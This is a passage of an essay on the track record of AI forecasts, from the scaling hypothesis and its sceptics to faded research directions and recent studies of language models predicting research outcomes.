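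Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) applied the argument to language models just after GPT-3. The hypothesis is that once a network design can be enlarged uniformly, training bigger versions on more varied data is enough to produce increasingly sophisticated behaviour. Branwen argued for it using the average error in predicting each character of English text. A model with an error of one to two bits per character writes text that sounds human for a few sentences. People have an error of about 0.7 bits. Spelling and grammar account for little of the remaining gap. Much of it comes from rare places where the next word depends on knowing, for example, that ice cream in a freezer does not melt or that a character died ten sentences ago. Even getting "he" and "she" right lowers the average error by less than 0.02 bits. By this argument, a model that closes the gap must have learned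 to handle the hardest cases, which require reasoning.

Branwen had known this argument for years and had not found it convincing, because it did not specify how much data or computation the last fraction of a bit would take. The results of other large models had even suggested to Branwen that the gains would fade by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 was well past that size and still on trend. Branwen had not foreseen GPT-3, but the essay did forecast what would come next. Branwen expected models 100 to 1,000 times larger to be affordable, and calculated that a thousandfold increase in compute would cut the loss by almost another 30%. Branwen wrote "I don't know" about what abilities this would bring, and knew of nobody who did.

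The essay was less accurate about companies. Branwen thought that Google and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to follow OpenAI but lacked the conviction, and that an arms race was unlikely. By April 2022 both had announced models larger than GPT-3. That May, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen made a new set of forecasts for the next two years and later added corrections:

| Forecast of May 2022 | Outcome |
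|---|---|
| Models will keep gaining from inner monologue and from training on their own best answers | Right; o1 and R1 use both |
| Google's PaLM will remain the largest dense model | Right, among models with a published design |
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly | Wrong within months of ChatGPT |
| A successor to Gato, a DeepMind model that could chat and control a robot arm, will handle code, forms, games and robots | No direct successor; DeepMind turned to chatbots |
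| Automated theorem proving may be close to a sudden improvement (a "wildcard") | Right in direction; olympiad gold in 2025 |
| The largest vision models will resist images altered to fool them | Not shown; researchers moved on |

Branwen calls the third row the most important wrong prediction but does not regret it because, in Branwen's view, nobody can predict what will suddenly excite the public. Nobody could have predicted the month, but Kokotajlo had expected popular chatbots a year earlier, so at least the direction was foreseeable. Branwen was more careful about timing in general, writing in the same text that most of what readers could imagine would happen within 10 to 20 years, but that most of it would not happen within two.

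Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, says he reached a similar view before either writer. He told Patel he had written a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever new techniques matter little. He now remembers listing seven things that do matter: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical measures that keep the numbers in a large network stable. Next-token prediction and reinforcement learning both count as scalable objectives, so the list fits reasoning models well.

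The document is unpublished, and Amodei's dates for it conflict. He places it in 2017 but also says that GPT-1 had just come out, which happened in June 2018. It is also unclear how much of his explanation, which mentions rewards for mathematics and code, was in the original and how much he added in 2026. For these reasons, his recollection is weaker evidence than anything Sutton or Branwen published. The public 2018 analysis *AI and compute*, which Amodei co-wrote, and the money OpenAI then spent on GPT-3 are better evidence. Even so, Amodei recalls that in 2019 he gave the idea about a 50% chance.

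### What the sceptics committed to

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the best-known critic of deep learning, the use of large neural networks with many layers. In January 2018, five months before GPT-1, he wrote in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) that the approach "may well be approaching a wall". He listed ten problems, including that deep learning had little ability to transfer what it learned, struggled with open-ended inference, was not transparent and did not use prior knowledge. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) noted that he worded these problems cautiously, many with the phrase "thus far".

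This was wrong as a forecast of progress, since no wall appeared in the next eight years. Its list of weaknesses was fairer, and researchers still cannot explain most of what happens inside a large network. But "thus far" limits the claims to the time of writing, so later results cannot refute them.

In December 2022 Marcus made seven predictions about GPT-4 in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*. The first was that it would be "a bull in a china shop, reckless and hard to control" and would still make stupid errors. GPT-4 did make such errors. In 2025 Marcus used the same words about the next model in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*, but he also guaranteed that it would be far better than GPT-4. Both predictions were safe, so they didn't help readers judge how much better GPT-5 would be.

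Marcus's list for 2024 ruled out more. He predicted seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, price wars and no massive advance, meaning either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. He later claimed that all seven of his predictions had come true. There was no GPT-5 that year, but in September o1 would have badly surprised anyone who relied on his prediction of no massive advance, because it was so much better than earlier models at competition mathematics.

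Marcus also made a rare forecast about method. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is just a taste of a "monster" GPT-4 says Gary Marcus*, he expected the industry to move towards hybrid systems that combine language models with other components, and gave Meta's Diplomacy program as an example. He was partly right. Agents run code and call search engines, and proof checkers verify their mathematics, but the reasoning itself comes from one network writing text.

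Yann LeCun accepted that learning from unlabelled data would be the bulk of AI, as his remark about the cake shows, but he doubted that text contained enough information. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a machine trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because nobody writes down anything so obvious. By 2023, chatbots were answering questions like this correctly. A model evidently can infer such facts from the many passages that describe their consequences, so the information was not missing from text as he had argued, although he could still reply that a right answer is not understanding.

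In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Nicholas Carlini (2025), a security researcher who studies language models, went back to talks he had given from about 2018 to 2021 and found that he had been "clearly and obviously wrong". He had seen language models as toys, useful at most for single tasks such as translation. When PaLM could explain jokes in 2022, his reaction was "tell me when it can do something useful". Around 2021, he also thought that training on next-token prediction would not produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs or give a model an internal picture of the world.

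His explanation of the error applies to other sceptics too. In 2012 Marcus had written of deep learning that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". Carlini used to hold a similar view, comparing language models to towers and hot-air balloons. Physics explains why a balloon can't leave the atmosphere, but no comparable law sets a limit for language models. Sceptics had only assumed there were limits, and models kept passing them. Carlini now advises sceptics to write down in advance which result would change their minds. In March 2025 he thought that producing new knowledge was perhaps the last barrier that might hold, although he found it hard to define. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

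Nostalgebraist gave the most detailed sceptical argument, in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). He wrote it in July, a month before Kokotajlo's essay, and posted it in November with a warning that he no longer fully agreed with it. He accepted that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would need most human abilities, but he doubted that any affordable increase in size would make models noticeably smarter. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt had done about as well as a fine-tuned BERT with a five-hundredth of the parameters. He reasoned that either GPT-3 had abilities that prompts did not reveal, or the extra size had added very little. He predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but "little will come of it".

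He was right about the impact but wrong about the reasoning. Minerva solved half of the MATH problems within a year, without any reinforcement learning. Shortly before GPT-4's release, he forecast in *gpt-4 prediction* that businesses would use it for roughly the same kinds of work as GPT-3 and "in roughly the same amounts". He said a model able to do all the work of a junior software developer would prove him wrong. GPT-4 could not do that, but OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2023 makes his forecast about the amount of use hard to defend.

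### Skill or selection

Anyone who looks for accurate forecasts after the event will find some. Suppose an informed writer's essay had a 5% chance of being as accurate as Kokotajlo's by luck. If 20 people had written such essays, the chance of at least one being that accurate would be 64%, and if only three had, it would be 14%. Nobody has counted the comparable essays, but there were probably few, because most forecasters avoid telling a whole story for the reason Kokotajlo gives, that parts of it are bound to be wrong. That makes skill a more likely explanation for his accuracy. However, many of his 35 predictions follow from one assumption, that language models would keep improving and become products, so they are not 35 separate successes.

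The selection problem is easier to see in Branwen's essay, which describes the progress of the 2010s as easy to predict "if you listened to the right people". It names, among others, Amodei, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. A reader in 2010 would have had to know which people to listen to. Their record on timing was also weaker than the praise suggests. *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis* quotes Legg's forecast, from the end of 2011, of an "impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", meaning one system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. No system did all of that by the end of 2019. Gato came close in 2022, but without hearing. Kokotajlo says that Amodei and several others at OpenAI and Anthropic expected artificial general intelligence to have arrived by now. People chosen because they predicted rapid progress will tend to expect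 it too early.

Thane (2025) asked Kokotajlo online whether he had predicted unusually well or had made ordinary extrapolations about something few people were watching. Kokotajlo answered that paying attention early is the best way to make unusually good predictions. He also remembered that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had found the essay "about right". If so, he had written down what a small group of insiders already thought. But attention can't have been enough, since Carlini studied language models for a living and Nostalgebraist knew GPT-3's results in as much detail as anyone.

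A correct forecast is less likely to be luck if events happen for the reason the forecaster gave. Kokotajlo's forecast about written reasoning mostly passes this test. He predicted that in 2024, models writing a long stream of notes would get distracted and drift into gibberish, even after fine-tuning, and that the method would work much less well than people had hoped. That was a fair description until September, when o1 showed that reinforcement learning could keep a model focused and coherent through a single long text. He expected the next progress to come from training groups of models, but it came first from one model thinking for longer. On agents, he predicted the result correctly but was wrong about how they would be trained. In the interview he says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

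Sutton's conclusion holds up better than his reason for it. He attributed the lesson to the falling cost of computation. But *AI and compute* had shown a year earlier that the largest training runs had grown far faster than Moore's law. Most of that growth came from developers paying to use more chips for longer.

Nostalgebraist's forecast was wrong, but he made a very good observation about testing language models. He argued that prompts badly underestimate what a model can do, because it is trained to continue a text plausibly, mistakes included, and not to perform as well as it can. He proposed measuring a model's abilities by rewarding success, for instance by making the model part of an agent that earns rewards. Three years later, OpenAI used rewards to train o1.

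Kokotajlo's next forecast, *AI 2027*, is a better test of his skill because readers were paying attention to it before anyone knew the outcome. He and his co-authors published it in April 2025. An early review by his own group found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that the boost AI gave to developers' work was only 17% of what they had predicted. Since then they have moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* harder to get right than his 2021 essay, since the essay mostly extended existing trends and the new scenario describes AI systems that take over AI research.

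## Research directions that faded, and arguments that discoveries cannot be forecast

Sutton, Branwen and Kokotajlo bet on methods that improve with scale, and they were largely right. A reader in 2017 could just as easily have bet on research that had famous authors and excellent early results but that today's reasoning models and agents hardly use. The philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch argue that nobody can forecast the content of a discovery. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well AI systems can predict research results.

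### Five directions that looked promising

Geoffrey Hinton thought that conventional image-recognition networks handled new viewpoints badly. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) replaced single neurons with capsules, groups of neurons that output a vector. The vector's length gives the probability that an object is present, and its direction encodes properties such as position and size. Each capsule predicts the larger objects it could be part of, and sends its output to the ones that several capsules agree on. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate was 0.25%, compared with 0.39% for a conventional network with four times as many parameters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 10.6%, about the same as conventional networks achieved when researchers first tried them on it. The researchers wrote that capsules probably needed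 "a lot more small insights" to outperform conventional networks.

Those insights did not come. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) reported that the best capsule network reached 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, while leading networks reached 90%. They tried 121 versions of the design and found that capsules in the middle layers sent their output to nearly the same place whatever the image showed, so the network was not assembling parts into objects. Many capsules also stopped responding during training. *Vanishing Activations* (Everett, Zhong and Leontidis, 2023) reported the same problems in later designs.

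Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a recurrent network to write descriptions of image-recognition networks as series of tokens. A program built and trained each described network, and used its accuracy as the reward for the recurrent network. The search tried 12,800 designs, running 800 GPUs at once, and the best had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10. That was 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best network of a similar type, but a network designed by people the same year reached 3.46%.

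A much simpler method did about as well. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, picked designs at random and abandoned the bad ones early. This gave an error rate of 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for a leading search method. They also checked 12 recent papers and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Branwen, once very interested in architecture search, wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that it had been "just a waste of compute" compared with enlarging a standard model.

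The technique has since been used more narrowly, to make trained models cheaper to run. Nvidia used it to build the reasoning models in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). Nvidia's current program prepares several alternatives for each layer, scores their quality, and calculates the best combination within a limit on memory or speed. In *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026), the program reduced an OpenAI model from 120 billion parameters to 88 billion. The smaller model generated text 2.82 times as fast on a single chip, with about the same accuracy. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes using the program to decide how much to cut from each mixture-of-experts layer.

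Evolution strategies are an alternative to reinforcement learning. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, made many copies of a network, changed the parameters of each slightly at random, and measured how well each copy performed. They then moved the original parameters towards the changes that had scored well:

new θ = θ + α/(nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

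Here θ is a parameter, n is the number of copies, Fᵢ is the score of copy i, σεᵢ is the random change to that copy's parameter, and α sets the step size. Suppose σ is 0.1 and α is 0.01, and two copies with ε of +1 and −1 score 8 and 6. The sum is 2, so the parameter rises by 0.1. The processors had to send each other only their scores, so the team could use 1,440 of them at once and teach a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes. On Atari games, an hour of this training took about as much computation as a day of a standard RL method, and scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28.

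Researchers largely ignored evolution strategies for language models because a random search among billions of parameters seemed hopeless. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the method can work for fine-tuning, with only 30 copies of the model per round. On Countdown, a task in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, a model with 3 billion parameters improved from 10.0% to 60.5%. The best result with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, was 32.5%. But Countdown is a small arithmetic task, and reinforcement learning remains the standard method.

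Meta-learning means using what a network learned on one task to learn the next one faster. Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced the best-known method, MAML, in 2017. It trains a network's starting parameters so that the network can learn a new task in a few more training steps. Two years later, Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from features the network already had, rather than from fast learning. GPT-3 then picked up tasks from its prompt after ordinary pretraining, which its developers described as a form of meta-learning.

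Memory-augmented networks learned to write to and read from a separate store of numbers. DeepMind's differentiable neural computer, published in *Nature* in October 2016, was trained on random graphs and could then find routes on a map of the London Underground. Language models use the text itself as a simpler memory. Attention lets the model use any part of that text, and agents can save notes to files. A reader who bet on the goals of meta-learning and external memory in 2017 would have correctly predicted that the field would move towards them, but not the methods it would use.

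Some of the original papers contained warning signs. Capsules did much worse on photographs than on digits, and the architecture search used a great deal of computation for a small gain. Salimans and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect trouble with large networks, but that problem looks less serious since the 2025 result. The ideas that succeeded had warning signs too. The smaller transformer scored lower than a rival model on translation into French, and in 2022 the best available formula suggested that the benefit of mixtures of experts would vanish in large models.

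Following the right people would not have been enough either, because some of the same researchers worked on both the directions that faded and the ones that lasted. Ilya Sutskever worked on both evolution strategies and GPT-f. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le wrote the architecture search paper together, and Zoph later worked on the Switch Transformer and Le on chain-of-thought prompting.

### A count of prize-winning papers

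Hindsight also shaped this list, since these five directions are famous partly because they disappointed people. The work that experts singled out at the time is a fairer sample. From 2017 to 2021, NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference, and ACL, the leading conference on language processing, together gave their top awards to 25 full-length research papers. That count excludes honourable mentions and prizes for short papers, datasets, demonstrations and special themes.

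A winner counts here if developers use its technique, or a direct descendant of it, to build or run today's reasoning models and agents. General theory and evaluation methods do not count.

| Year | NeurIPS winners | ACL winners | Clear cases | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | None | Search during play in poker |
| 2018 | 4 | 3 | None | None |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | None | Training a translator partly on its own output |
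| 2020 | 3 | 1 | GPT-3 | None |
| 2021 | 6 | 1 | None | Choosing a vocabulary of tokens |
| Total | 18 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

The share is therefore 4% counting only the clear cases, or 16% including all the doubtful ones. Of the three doubtful papers, the poker paper by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm has the best claim to be counted. Their program recalculated its strategy during a hand, and Brown later helped to develop o1. Reasoning models do not use the poker algorithm, but they also do better with more computation before answering. The 2019 paper addressed a real problem, that ordinary training never exposes a model to its own mistakes, but RL on language models solves it in another way. The third paper concerns the choice of a vocabulary, which every language model needs, but most developers still use older methods.

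Papers on the transformer, learning from human preferences and expert iteration all appeared at the 2017 NeurIPS conference, and none of them won an award. A paper on capsule networks appeared there too.

A different choice of conferences would change the count somewhat, since BERT won a best-paper award in 2019 at NAACL, ACL's North American sister conference. The count is also a poor measure of how well experts forecast, because award committees also look for rigour and originality, and many theoretical papers were never meant for use in products. Still, a reader who used the awards to predict what would matter would have found one of the main ideas and missed most of the others. GPT-3 won its award only after many people had already tried it.

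### Can anyone predict a discovery?

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that discoveries cannot, in principle, be forecast. The growth of knowledge affects the course of history, but nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, because a forecaster who could state a future theory in full would already have that theory. Deutsch likewise holds that anyone who predicts the content of a discovery has already made it.

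The exact content of a discovery cannot be forecast, since anyone who could have described FlashAttention exactly in 2018 would have invented it four years early. But a forecaster can still predict that attention will get faster, or judge which published ideas will spread. At the end of 2021, a forecaster could have picked out most of the techniques in reasoning models from published work.

Picking out a promising idea is hard to distinguish from discovering a new one when the discovery combines old ideas. STaR combined written reasoning with training a model on its own successes, and anyone who had described that loop in enough detail in 2020 would have invented it. Polu and Sutskever proposed continuous self-improvement that year, which gave the direction and part of the method, but their proposal did not include giving the model hints after failures or having it reason in ordinary language.

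An idea's success can also be hard to foresee after the idea has been published. Diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step, date from 2015. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, nobody expected them to take over image generation after June 2020, and Branwen had not seen anyone try to explain afterwards why people should have expected it. In the same essay, Branwen was following a rival to the transformer that does not use attention. According to a later note, such networks have remained "distinctly inferior" and nobody uses them in practice.

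A forecaster can also estimate when a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* does this with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for things with no natural lifespan. If the last big advance came a years ago, the chance that the next is more than r years away is:

P = a / (a + r)

The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 50% chance that the next advance of the same size is more than nine years away and a 25% chance that it comes within three. According to the essay, such an advance would probably have effects quickly, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building larger models, and laboratories now have the computers for that. The essay also assumes that laboratories already have candidate ideas. The probability estimate is very rough, since it rests on one interval and on a judgement about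 which advances are equally large, but Popper's argument gives no reason to reject it.

### The view from 2018

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answered a writer who thought it "extremely unlikely" that a successor to language models could go from first conception to artificial general intelligence in seven years. Byrnes asked readers to imagine someone predicting in 2018 that an approach that was then little more than a paper or two would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers within seven years. It would also pass PhD qualifying exams in every field and solve new olympiad problems, although the best AI of 2018 could not pass an eighth-grade science test. Byrnes wrote that readers would have called this extremely unlikely too, even though it happened.

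The writer replied that language models had not become general intelligence after seven years, so their progress was not evidence that seven years could be enough. The length of time also depends on where one starts counting. About four decades passed between the invention of backpropagation, the method for calculating how each parameter affects the error, and the first great success of deep learning. Researchers with rival programmes themselves expected slow progress. LeCun, for example, had said his would need at least a decade and probably much more.

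Byrnes agreed that the example was only suggestive, but he thought it supported starting near even odds for seven years, and he asked what could justify a figure below 10%. Computing power, software and trained people are far more plentiful than in 2018, although the writer doubted that tools made for neural networks would help with a very different approach. The writer also cited Deutsch and called it nearly pointless to guess probabilities for new science. Byrnes reasonably replied that if nobody can know how long a new approach will take, nobody has grounds for calling seven years extremely unlikely.

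But Byrnes's example also has a selection problem, because he chose an approach that had succeeded. Someone who made the same prediction in 2018 about capsule networks, which were also the subject of a few papers, would have been wrong. A forecaster could reasonably doubt such a prediction about each approach and still think that one of them might succeed. If 20 approaches each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 33%.

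### Testing forecasts of research

Three recent studies directly measured how well AI systems forecast research. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models could predict which of two ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks, for instance which of two methods would more often get around a model's safety training. They took the pairs and results from conference papers. A version of GPT-4.1 that they fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs, and that could look up earlier papers, picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without fine-tuning, leading models did about as well as guessing.

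The team also recruited 25 language researchers to judge 45 of the pairs. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), the best expert on each topic averaged 60.0% (27 pairs), and the AI system was right on 29 (64.4%), only two more than the best experts. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system was right 21 times, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve. The 77% is much firmer evidence that past results contain usable information about which methods work.

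Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, covered 4,760 advances in eight fields from January 2024 to March 2026. They asked six models whether an advance would happen, which of four mechanisms would make it possible, how to achieve it, and when it would appear. In a separate test, people and GPT-4o received the same background information on 100 advances in AI:

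| Question | Guessing | Best of six models, all fields | People, AI only | GPT-4o, AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which mechanism? | 25% | 79.2% | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| Will it happen? | 50% | 52.6% | 73.0% | 52.5% |

Choosing a mechanism from a list is much easier than thinking of one. When GPT-5.4, the best model at choosing, had to propose its own approaches, they scored 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what scientists did. This fits Deutsch's distinction, since the list already contains the discovery. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the proposals' score for detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2, but their score for similarity rose only from 2.2 to 3.3.

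On questions about whether an advance would happen, always answering "no" would have scored 57%, better than any of the models. But some of these questions were extremely specific. One asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of compound strengthens opioid pain relief in mice without further affecting their breathing. GPT-5.4 answered "no" on the sensible grounds that such a narrow finding was unlikely by any particular date, but the answer was wrong.

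All six models tended to predict dates that were too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and almost three years for GPT-4o. Part of this error comes from the sample, which contains only advances that had happened by March 2026, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would tend to look late. But the models also predicted too late a date on one question set in advance. The record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6% in April 2026 and reached 83% in May, sooner than any of the models expected.

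Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, tested whether language models can predict research topics. For each of 52 areas of machine learning and 12 starting months, a model read earlier papers and proposed five research ideas. Another model then checked whether papers from roughly the next four months matched them. With the best method, at least one of Qwen2.5-14B's five ideas matched a later paper in 95% of the 624 cases, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1.

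Qwen's ideas were also much vaguer, averaging 6.5 on a generality scale from 0 to 12, compared with 3.6 for GPT-4.1. Across the models rated on this scale, the share of ideas that had a match rose from about 21% among the most specific to 41% among the vaguest. This makes Qwen's higher score less impressive, though vagueness may not explain the whole difference.

In these studies, AI systems could often name a plausible direction and recognize a method from a list, but they were poor at judging feasibility and timing. None of the studies included the leading models of late 2026.

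These experiments leave human foresight much less tested. The topic study had no human forecasters, only people who judged matches in an earlier experiment. Wen's experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction. Wu's participants answered after many of the events had happened, though they were told to skip any they recognized, and they were compared with only one model, GPT-4o. The two human results also conflict, perhaps because two methods from the same paper often perform about equally well. Nobody in these experiments had to predict which lines of research would matter in five years. To test that, researchers would have to give experts a full year's published ideas, record which ones they expected to last, and wait to see which did.
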